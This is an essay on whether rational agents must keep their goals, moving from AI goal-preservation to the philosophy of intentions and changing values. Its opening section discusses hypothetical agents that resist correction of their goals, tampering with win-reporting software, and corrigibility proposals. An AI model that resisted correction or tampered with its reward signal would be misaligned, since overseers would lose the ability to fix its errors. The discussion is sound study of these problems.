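The realistic robot refuses. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal by its original utility function, then all its later choices will be too, even if it can rewrite itself at any time. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent switched to a policy that would act suboptimally by its original utility function after some possible observation. The agent gives every possible observation a positive probability, so switching would have a lower expected value than keeping the old policy. But the agent was choosing optimally, so it would not have switched. An earlier result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) covered agents that modify themselves only when they expect a strict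 improvement. Everitt and colleagues' theorem also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

An agent that keeps its goal may still not behave as its designer wanted. A realistic chess program would leave its utility function alone, but it might tamper with the software that reports who has won. The theorem also assumes that an agent's changes to itself do not affect what it observes, which excludes cases where others respond to its goals. Suppose a vandal threatens to cut down the trees by the road unless the robot pays. If the robot visibly stopped caring about those trees, the vandal would gain nothing by threatening them, and more trees might survive. Omohundro also recognises that some exceptional systems will want to change their utility functions.

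It can even be unclear whether a goal has changed. In Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), Omohundro imagines a chess program that should also play checkers, and so needs a weight for each game. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to clarify such goals and express them as utility functions. But if the original instructions did not specify the weights, several utility functions would fit them, and preserving the goal does not determine which one the program should use.

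### Whether abandoning a goal is a mistake

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. Before the update, the robot has the goal of growing trees and can be working towards it. After the update, it no longer has that goal, so it is not failing to take the means to any goal it has. On their view, abandoning the goal does not make the robot instrumentally irrational at any time. They do not deny that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it.

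This is convincing when a goal simply fades, since the agent has made no decision that could be a mistake, but less so when the agent chooses the change. The robot still wants trees when it decides whether to accept the update. If it chooses by its present goal and can predict the result, it will prefer 10 to 3. So whether the timing problem matters in practice depends on how a system makes decisions. The problem gives no reason to expect a realistic agent, in Everitt and colleagues' sense, to accept the update.

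Southan and colleagues allow that an agent that believes an outcome is wrong may have another kind of reason to keep its goal, which is to avoid becoming an agent that would bring that outcome about. But this reason comes from a moral belief, and the argument for goal preservation is supposed to work for any goal.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested how general the argument is by asking what an instrumentally rational agent would favour if its intrinsic desires were selected at random. He found some bias towards preserving desires. This bias doesn't guarantee that every agent would favour keeping its desires, since an agent could have unusual ones, such as the desire to have different desires.

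### Correcting a mistaken goal

The robot's incentive to refuse the update does not show that the update would harm it. The lawn is worth 3 by the robot's current goal and 12 by the goal it would have after the update. Having the current goal means using the first valuation, so the robot's use of it cannot be independent evidence that the current goal is better.

The incentive is also the same whether the goal is good or bad. Suppose the designer wanted trees that survive, but wrote a program that counts trees planted. The robot plants thousands of saplings in soil where they will die, and values the result at 10. The designer offers a correction that would make it plant fewer trees and look after them. The robot values that outcome at 3, so it has the same reason to refuse the correction as it had to refuse the lawn.

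Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent will resist changes of this kind. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the term "corrigibility" for the opposite property, a system's willingness to cooperate when its designers try to correct it. They examined a proposal to compensate the system for being corrected. If accepting correction is worth 3 to the system and refusing is worth 10, a bonus of 7 for accepting would make it indifferent. A larger bonus would give it a reason to provoke a correction, and a smaller one would leave it with a reason to resist. Even with the right bonus, the system would have no reason to protect the button or cable that the designer uses to correct it, and might let that equipment break.

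Designers could also give the robot a stable basic goal from which it derives the others. If it wants to grow whatever its owner would like, then learning that the owner wants surviving trees changes its beliefs and derived goals, and it has no reason to resist. Everitt and colleagues warn that if learning changes the utility function itself, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that does not learn, because, judged by its present utility function, later ones are mistakes. So the utility function has to stay fixed while the robot's estimate of what the owner wants changes.

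A robot with this design can be both stable and correctable, at least where the owner's wishes are concerned. But an error in its basic goal, such as treating whoever holds the remote control as the owner, would be as hard to correct as the error about saplings.

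## Deciding whether rationality requires stable desires

Mina has cared about chess since childhood. One morning she finds that she cares about birds instead. She has learnt nothing new about either, had no tournaments coming up, and will enjoy watching birds exactly as much as she would have enjoyed playing chess. Nobody can exploit her, because she will not change back. If the change is still irrational, she must have broken a diachronic requirement, a supposed rule of rationality about how a person's attitudes at different times must fit together.

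Rules about attitudes at a single time are less controversial than rules about attitudes across time. A man is irrational if he intends to catch the nine o'clock train, believes that he has to leave now to catch it, and doesn't intend to leave. Philosophers looking for similar rules across time have mostly studied intentions, where the case for stability is easiest to make.

### Whether intentions have to persist

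The simplest rule would turn the positive persistence axiom into a requirement: if you intend on Monday to do something on Friday, you ought still to intend it on Friday. Ferrero (2012), in *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality*, rejects this rule because it lets people create a reason to do something merely by deciding to do it. Under the rule, a man who decided on a whim to drink a bottle of whisky on Friday would be irrational if he then stayed sober. We could restrict the rule to people who still believe on Friday that they have good reasons to act. But if they believe those reasons are decisive, they ought to intend to act whether or not they decided to on Monday. The earlier decision makes a difference mainly when the reasons leave more than one option open.

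In the standard example, from Jean-Paul Sartre, a student in German-occupied France has to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. He thinks neither choice is better, but he does not think they are equally good, because he has no common measure for loyalty to his mother and loyalty to his country. Philosophers call such options incommensurable. Suppose he decides on Monday to stay and on Tuesday to go, although his view of the reasons has not changed.

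Michael Bratman, whose theory of planning inspired the BDI logics, thinks that the student makes a mistake on Tuesday. In the wording that Ferrero quotes, a person is always "locally irrational" if she intends to do something later, remains confident throughout that her grounds adequately support this intention, and yet abandons it when the time comes. "Locally" means that something has gone wrong at this point, even if she has good reasons overall for letting it go wrong. The argument in Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, runs roughly as follows:

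1. Governing your own life over time takes more than governing yourself at each moment. Your choices must also be connected, as the steps of a plan are.
2. These connections resemble the ones between people who act together. If two people paint a house together, each intends that they do it partly through the other's intentions, and each fits her work around the other's. Someone who carries out yesterday's plan treats her earlier self in a similar way.
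3. When the student switches, he breaks the connection, although on each day he acts on something he values.
4. People who govern themselves over time have doing so as one of their ends, and this end favours keeping to the plan when their other reasons do not settle the matter.

The comparison with painters is imperfect, because today's self can't influence yesterday's, but Bratman points out that the same is true of the generations who build a cathedral. The end in step 4 also has to be worth having. Mintoff (2002), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, discusses the simpler possibility that an agent may just want to stick to what she has decided, which Bratman had once raised without endorsing. Bratman now thinks that an end like this would amount to a liking for mental tidiness. Self-government seems more valuable, and it also helps to explain willpower, for example in someone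 who resolves in the morning to have one drink at a party but thinks once there that more would be better. But other ends can outweigh self-government, and Bratman (2017) calls the resulting position "a modest plan conservatism" in *Rational Planning Agency*.

Ferrero objects that the rule makes a difference only when the earlier plan has not made either option better. If the student had already sold his bicycle and told the Free French he was not coming, staying might now be the better choice, and he would need no special rule to choose it. If these steps leave the options as incommensurable as before, it is hard to see why Monday's decision should matter to him. Constantly changing plans wastes time and effort, but this supports a general policy of sticking to plans and does not make each change irrational. Sergio Tenenbaum, in *On self-governance over time* (2021), accepts that self-government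 can support rules about attitudes at one time but doubts that it can support rules about attitudes at different times.

### The case for no requirement at all

In *Minimalism about Intention*, Tenenbaum denies that intentions for the future create any requirements of their own. The requirements created by what one is already doing and what one judges to be good are enough. A driver who decides to take the left fork, and then turns right because both roads are equally good, has done nothing irrational.

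His harder example is Larry, who finds the lives of a professional footballer and a stay-at-home father incommensurable. Larry decides on football and spends $200 on a ball and a net. The next day he abandons the idea, tells Barcelona he is leaving the team, and becomes a stay-at-home father. He has wasted $200 and does seem foolish.

Tenenbaum changes the story to find out why. In the new version, Larry mishears a telephone call, believes that the manager has dropped him, and gives up football. His cousin then calls to clear up the misunderstanding, and Larry decides, without further thought, to be a father. He seems just as foolish as before, but he has broken no persistence requirement, because he had a good reason to drop his intention. So the impression of foolishness is poor evidence for such a requirement.

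Tenenbaum thinks we imagine Larry going on like this, buying footballs and giving them away until he has no money left. That would be irrational, since Larry needs money whatever he does with his life. But it does not follow that each change is irrational, just as the danger of accepting every drink at a party does not mean that a guest should refuse each one. If Larry changes his mind only once and has the happy family life he expected, it is hard to say what mistake he made.

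In *A counterfactual account of diachronic structural rationality*, Altner (2021) describes a version of Sartre's example that seems to require a stronger rule. The student decides to fight, regrets leaving her mother, decides to stay, feels she is betraying her political ideals, and decides to fight again. She keeps switching until she can do neither. Tenenbaum can explain what is wrong here without a persistence requirement, because the student believed throughout that she ought to do one or the other. He has more trouble explaining what she gains from making a decision if it puts her under no obligation. He answers that intentions usually last unless something interferes, which makes them useful, just as a reliable alarm clock is useful to someone who has no duty to get up.

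### Weaker requirements

John Broome's requirement is less strict than Bratman's. An intention must last until the agent reconsiders it, believes that she has carried it out, or believes that she cannot. The last two conditions resemble the exit rules for single-minded agents. Broome mainly wants to capture the idea that people generally do what they decide to do, so he prohibits losing an intention without noticing. Altner objects that the wavering student obeys this rule, because she reconsiders every time.

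Tenenbaum raises a different objection to the rule. Suppose a driver will pass fifty forks where both roads are equally good. Deciding while driving tires her, so she makes all fifty decisions before she leaves, knowing that she will remember about forty. If forgetting an intention were irrational, and she had a reason to avoid irrationality, the ten or so she will forget would count against planning ahead. But they give her no reason to put off all fifty decisions until she is driving.

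Ferrero treats an intention as a summary of earlier thinking. For example, a hiker studies the map at breakfast and decides to turn back at the second bridge, but by the time she gets there, she has forgotten why. If she thinks that she remembers the decision correctly, that it is still sound, and that working it out again would take too much time or effort, she should keep to it, unless she forms another intention that she considers equally well supported. This rule is about the attitudes she has at the bridge, one of which is a memory. If she has forgotten the decision altogether, she breaks no rule by walking on. The account fits Sartre's student less well than the hiker, because his reasoning never reached a conclusion that his decision could summarise.

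The proposals give different verdicts on a driver who has decided to take the left fork, although she thinks both roads equally good:

| What the driver does | Bratman | Broome | Ferrero | Tenenbaum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgets her decision and turns right | Not covered | Irrational | Allowed | Allowed |
| Remembers it, but turns right on a whim | Irrational | Irrational | Allowed | Allowed |
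| Thinks again, still finds the roads equal, and turns right | Irrational | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Hears that the left road is flooded, and turns right | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Sarah Paul proposes treating the strict rule as good advice. On her view, people have to follow it often enough to remain capable of making commitments, but they don't have to follow it every time, and the spontaneity of some unplanned changes may make a life better.

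Fernando Rudy-Hiller replies to all of these weaker views in *In defense of a strong persistence requirement on intention* (2020). He argues that a person deciding between incomparable options knows her reasons will not settle the question, so she settles it herself. If she thought she could drop her choice tomorrow for an option that was no better, she would not have settled anything. The commitment to persist is therefore part of deciding, and she cannot reject it as somebody else's rule. He also doubts that a person becomes spontaneous in any valuable way by dropping plans for insufficient reasons, like a cinemagoer who keeps changing her mind about which film to see. A good reason to do something unplanned supports the alternative, so even the strict rule allows her to switch.

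This explains why decisions feel binding better than a liking for consistency would. But it also seems to imply that the driver at the fork is bound by her decision, which is too strong. She may well have decided on the left so that she could stop thinking about it, while being happy to turn right if she felt like it. In that case, she has made no commitment that anyone would want to hold her to.

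### What carries over to desires

Very little of this applies to Mina. When she wanted to play chess, she had not settled a question, and she could have wanted to watch birds at the same time. Bratman notes that people often have ends they know they can't all achieve, whereas their intentions should be ones they can carry out together. So Rudy-Hiller's argument about deciding has no counterpart for desiring.

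Ferrero's rule applies to desires that result from reasoning, but not to basic desires. Ann wanted a job because she had worked out that it would suit her. If she has since forgotten the details, her remaining desire can stand in for that reasoning, and she would be unwise to drop it when she is tired and has learnt nothing new. A basic desire, such as Mina's for chess, has no earlier reasoning to stand in for.

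Internalised ideals are a different case if they are beliefs, as they are in the logic of Adam, Herzig and Longin. Someone with the same evidence as yesterday should usually have the same beliefs, which gives moral convictions some rational stability. Tenenbaum argues that even this is not a separate persistence requirement. Reasonable jurors may disagree about whether the evidence is strong enough to believe that the defendant is guilty. If a confident juror and a cautious one can both be rational, a confident juror who becomes cautious overnight can be rational too. Repeated reversals are more worrying, because they give her evidence that she judges this kind of question unreliably. Somebody whose verdict on a moral dilemma changes every week should probably be less confident in it, but this does not mean she has to keep her first verdict.

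Long projects depend on lasting desires. According to Ferrero, anyone who intends to carry out a long project must believe that she will continue to approve of it until the end, as long as she can still carry it out. A woman who starts a five-year novel must expect that she will still want to write it in the fourth year. But this requirement concerns her present belief about her desires, and she can also meet it by writing short stories instead. For ordinary people, Ferrero treats continuous approval as an ideal to approach, since every writer has bad weeks and can get through some of them with habits and reminders.

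In the early 1980s, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt separated caring about something from merely wanting it. A desire can come and go in a moment, but a person who cared about something only for a moment would be no different from a person acting on impulse. He later added that if we care about something, we want to go on wanting it, and are disposed to revive the desire if it begins to fade. In the notation of agent logics, caring about φ would then include two desires:

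Des_i φ ∧ Des_i G Des_i φ

An agent may find φ desirable and also find it desirable that she always find φ desirable. Without the persistence axioms, neither attitude implies that she always will (G Des_i φ), so the desire may still fade against her wishes.

On Frankfurt's account, if Mina really cared about chess, the fading of her interest should have troubled her, and she might have tried to revive it by playing an old friend. This is a plausible account of caring, but it does not show that she was irrational to stop. Similarly, a friendship must last longer than a minute to count as one, but people can end long friendships without being irrational. Frankfurt also thought that people often cannot choose what they care about, which makes it harder to blame Mina for the change.

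### Judging an agent by her present state

In the 2010s, Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss defended a view that would completely clear Mina of irrationality. They argue that what is rational for a person now depends only on her current mental states. Her past preferences have no more authority over her than a stranger's. She may take account of them, for example if she thinks her earlier self knew something she has forgotten, just as she might take account of a friend's advice.

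Hedden supports this with puzzles about personal identity. Suppose a machine destroys Mina's body while making two exact copies, and one copy wakes up loving chess while the other wakes up loving birds. If people must keep their basic preferences, we have to know which copy is Mina, if either is, before we can say whether the one who loves birds is irrational. It seems we should not have to settle that question to judge her rationality. Another reason is that a person should be able to tell, at least in principle, whether her attitudes are rational. If Mina forgot that she had ever played chess, even a perfect examination of her own mind would not reveal any mistake.

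The usual complaint is that this view cannot explain what is wrong with people who waver. In Altner's example, the student could be rational every day and still do nothing for either cause. Defenders can reply that she remembers having wavered and can predict that she will do it again, so she already has a reason to take steps against it, such as leaving on the next boat. Many people also care now about how their lives will look as a whole, which gives them a present reason not to abandon one project after another. But a student who had no such concern, and could not predict her own behaviour, would not be open to criticism on this view. Tenenbaum, by contrast, can criticise the whole pattern even if every change in it was acceptable.

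Russell (2021), in *The Myth of a State of Intending*, argues that we can explain how people coordinate their own actions over time without assuming that intending is a mental state. If he is right, the Intend operators of BDI logics describe something an agent does, and a designer should be careful about drawing conclusions about desires from how those operators behave.

### Changing one's values on purpose

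In her 2018 book on aspiration, Agnes Callard discusses people who set out to change what they value. For example, a student takes a music appreciation class because she wants to love classical music, though it bores her now. She may have to promise herself a treat for sitting through a whole symphony. She already thinks there is something valuable in the music, but knows she does not yet grasp it properly. Callard calls her reasons "proleptic", meaning that she acts on a value in anticipation of understanding it.

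If rationality required keeping one's basic desires, this student would be irrational for succeeding. Callard's example is also awkward for the view that only present states matter. On that view, she could simply be satisfying a present desire to love music, but then she ought to be equally pleased with a pill that made her like whatever the orchestra played. She wants to hear what is good in the music, and she expects her later self to judge better than she can now whether the effort was worthwhile.

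An agent cannot always foresee how her values will change. L. A. Paul (a different philosopher from Sarah Paul) argued in 2014 that some experiences are transformative in two ways. They teach a person something she could not have learnt otherwise, and they change what she cares about most. Her main example is having a first child. Ann could calculate the expected value of a job because she knew what free weekends were worth to her. Someone without children may not be able to estimate how much being a parent would be worth to her, and if she becomes one, she may no longer hold the values she used to make the choice.

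Paul thinks that most people want to decide whether to have a child by imagining their own future, and that relying on the average satisfaction parents report would leave this out. She suggests that they instead decide whether they want to discover what the new life, with its new preferences, would be like. Her argument implies that such a change is harder to choose rationally, but it gives no reason to think that a parent was rationally required to keep the desires she had before the birth.

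### The Russian nobleman

Derek Parfit describes a man who tries to guard against a change in his values. A young Russian nobleman will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically. He can revoke it only with his wife's consent, and he asks her to promise never to give it, even if he begs her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as no longer existing. In middle age he does lose them, and he asks her to let him revoke the document.

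Parfit suggests that the wife may reasonably feel bound to the young man, and feel that his older self cannot release her from the promise. It may seem to her that she has obligations to two different people. But this is a moral problem, and it does not settle whether either man is irrational.

The young man does what Frankfurt would expect of somebody who cares about his ideals. Bratman, however, says that Ulysses tied to the mast is managing his later self rather than governing himself over time, and by his standards the same would be true of the young man. The older man decisively rejects the plan, so the goal of governing himself over time gives him little reason to carry it out. Ferrero thinks that such a massive and permanent change falls outside any rule that connects a person's attitudes. The young man can only deal with the older one as he would with another agent.

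Hedden and Moss would treat all changes this way. If the young man and the old man each act sensibly on the desires and beliefs they have at the time, both are rational. Asking whether the young man may bind the old one is then like asking whether he may bind another person, such as his brother.

Altner's own proposal gives the young man's plan more support. He thinks a person should reconsider an intention if and only if she has new information that would have changed her overall assessment when she first deliberated. Sartre's student should reconsider if her mother falls seriously ill, for example, but not because she feels a regret that she could have predicted. In the nobleman's case, news that the peasants would lose the land to moneylenders might be a reason to reconsider. The discovery that he now enjoys being rich would not be, because the young man expected exactly that and discounted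 it. The rule therefore supports his original plan, but it holds him at fifty to standards he no longer accepts.

In *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People*, Aditi Bagchi is more sympathetic to the older man. She argues that because people continually revise their values, binding commitments favour their earlier values at the expense of later ones. She regards fickleness as a valuable moral feature of persons, although it conflicts with other moral interests. L. A. Paul's argument also counts against the young man's certainty, since he has never owned an estate and may not know what he would learn from owning one. Callard might reply for him that he never aspired to become a contented landowner, so his later values lack the authority of values he had worked to acquire.

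### Changes with a bad history

These verdicts depend partly on how the nobleman came to change, and a rule about stability does not distinguish a man who has learnt something from one who has grown lazy. The social theorist Jon Elster made the history of a desire the central issue in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*. He uses the term "adaptive preferences" for attitudes like that of the fox in the fable. The fox would not dislike the grapes if he could reach them, and his dislike comes from a process that reduces his frustration without his noticing.

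Suppose the nobleman's wife keeps her promise and the peasants get the land. Within a month he says that property is a burden and he is glad to be rid of it. He has returned to something like his youthful ideals, so he has improved by the standard of stability. On Elster's account, the change is faulty, since the nobleman dislikes the estate only because he can't have it.

Elster distinguishes sour grapes from deliberately learning to want what one can have, and from changing one's mind through experience. One clue is whether the desire returns when the option becomes available again. If a court returned the estate and the nobleman immediately wanted it again, his indifference was probably sour grapes. But if he had managed estates and lived without them, and preferred the latter, the court's decision should not change his preference.

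Ann's two possible histories differ in the same way. If she stops wanting the job because she hears about the weekends, she is responding to a fact about the job, but if she stops wanting it because the firm has refused her, she is only making the refusal easier to bear. A logic that records what Ann wants each day can't distinguish these cases unless it also records why her desires changed.

Stable desires can have a bad history too. A girl who grows up where no woman goes to university may never want to go. Her lack of desire is stable, but she might have wanted a degree if she had thought she could get one. Unconscious adaptation is not always faulty, however. Someone who loses the use of her legs and gradually comes to care less about mountains and more about music may have adjusted without deciding to, and may also have found something worth caring about. A desire's history is a reason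 to examine it, but the result depends on what reasons the person can give for the desire now.

### Weighing past, present and future values

Richard Pettigrew proposed in 2019 that a person whose values change should decide somewhat as a group does. She gives weights to the values she had, has and expects to have, and chooses the option with the highest weighted average. Suppose that the nobleman is fifty and can still decide what happens to the estate. He knows what he valued at twenty-five, and expects to soften a little by seventy-five:

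| Option | Value by his standards at 25 | At 50 | At 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the land away | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Keep it | 0 | 8 | 6 |

If he gives weights of 0.2 to his past values, 0.5 to his present ones and 0.3 to his future ones, the averages are:

- Give the land away: 0.2 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.5
- Keep it: 0.2 × 0 + 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 = 5.8

If the nobleman's present values have a weight of 0.5, he should keep the land. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 instead, giving it away would score 6.1 and keeping it 4.2, so he should give it away. Pettigrew does not think there is one correct set of weights for everybody. This makes the method flexible, but people who disagree about the nobleman can then restate their disagreement as one about weights. If the nobleman uses his present values to choose the weights, those values also have more influence than a weight of 0.5 would give them.

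The calculation assumes that one unit of value at twenty-five is worth the same as one unit at fifty. Doubling all the numbers in the first column would describe the same youthful preferences, but giving the land away would then score 6.5 under the original weights and win. Economists have the same difficulty when they compare how much different people want things. The nobleman could try to set a common scale by finding something he has valued equally all his life, such as his wife's company, but he has changed so much that he may not be sure he has always valued it equally.

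It is also unclear why a desire the agent no longer has should count at all. Richard Brandt imagined a six-year-old who wants to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday. At fifty he would hate it, and the child's wish seems to give him no reason to go. Parfit pointed out that some desires are implicitly conditional on their own persistence, as when someone wants to swim this evening only if she still feels like it then. A supporter of weighing could leave such desires out. The nobleman's ideal was unconditional, because he wanted the peasants to have the land whatever he came to want later. But the six-year-old might also insist that he wants the ride whatever he comes to want later, and this would hardly give him more reason to go at fifty.

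Future values raise another problem when they depend on the choice. If the nobleman keeps the estate, he may come to love it, and if he gives it away, he may become proud of having done so. If he judges each option by the values it would produce, he has an incentive to choose whichever would make him easiest to please, much as the hedonistic robot did.

The method also does not guarantee stable decisions. Suppose the nobleman applies it at twenty-five and predicts his later values correctly. He gives a weight of 0.5 to his current values, 0.3 to those he will have at fifty and 0.2 to those he will have at seventy-five. Giving the land away scores 6.6 and keeping it scores 3.6, so he plans to give it away. At fifty, he gives half the weight to the values he has then and decides to keep it. He could prevent the reversal by always giving each age a weight of one third. Giving the land away would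 then score about 5.7 and keeping it about 4.7 whenever he did the calculation, but at fifty he would have to give up an estate he very much wants to keep.
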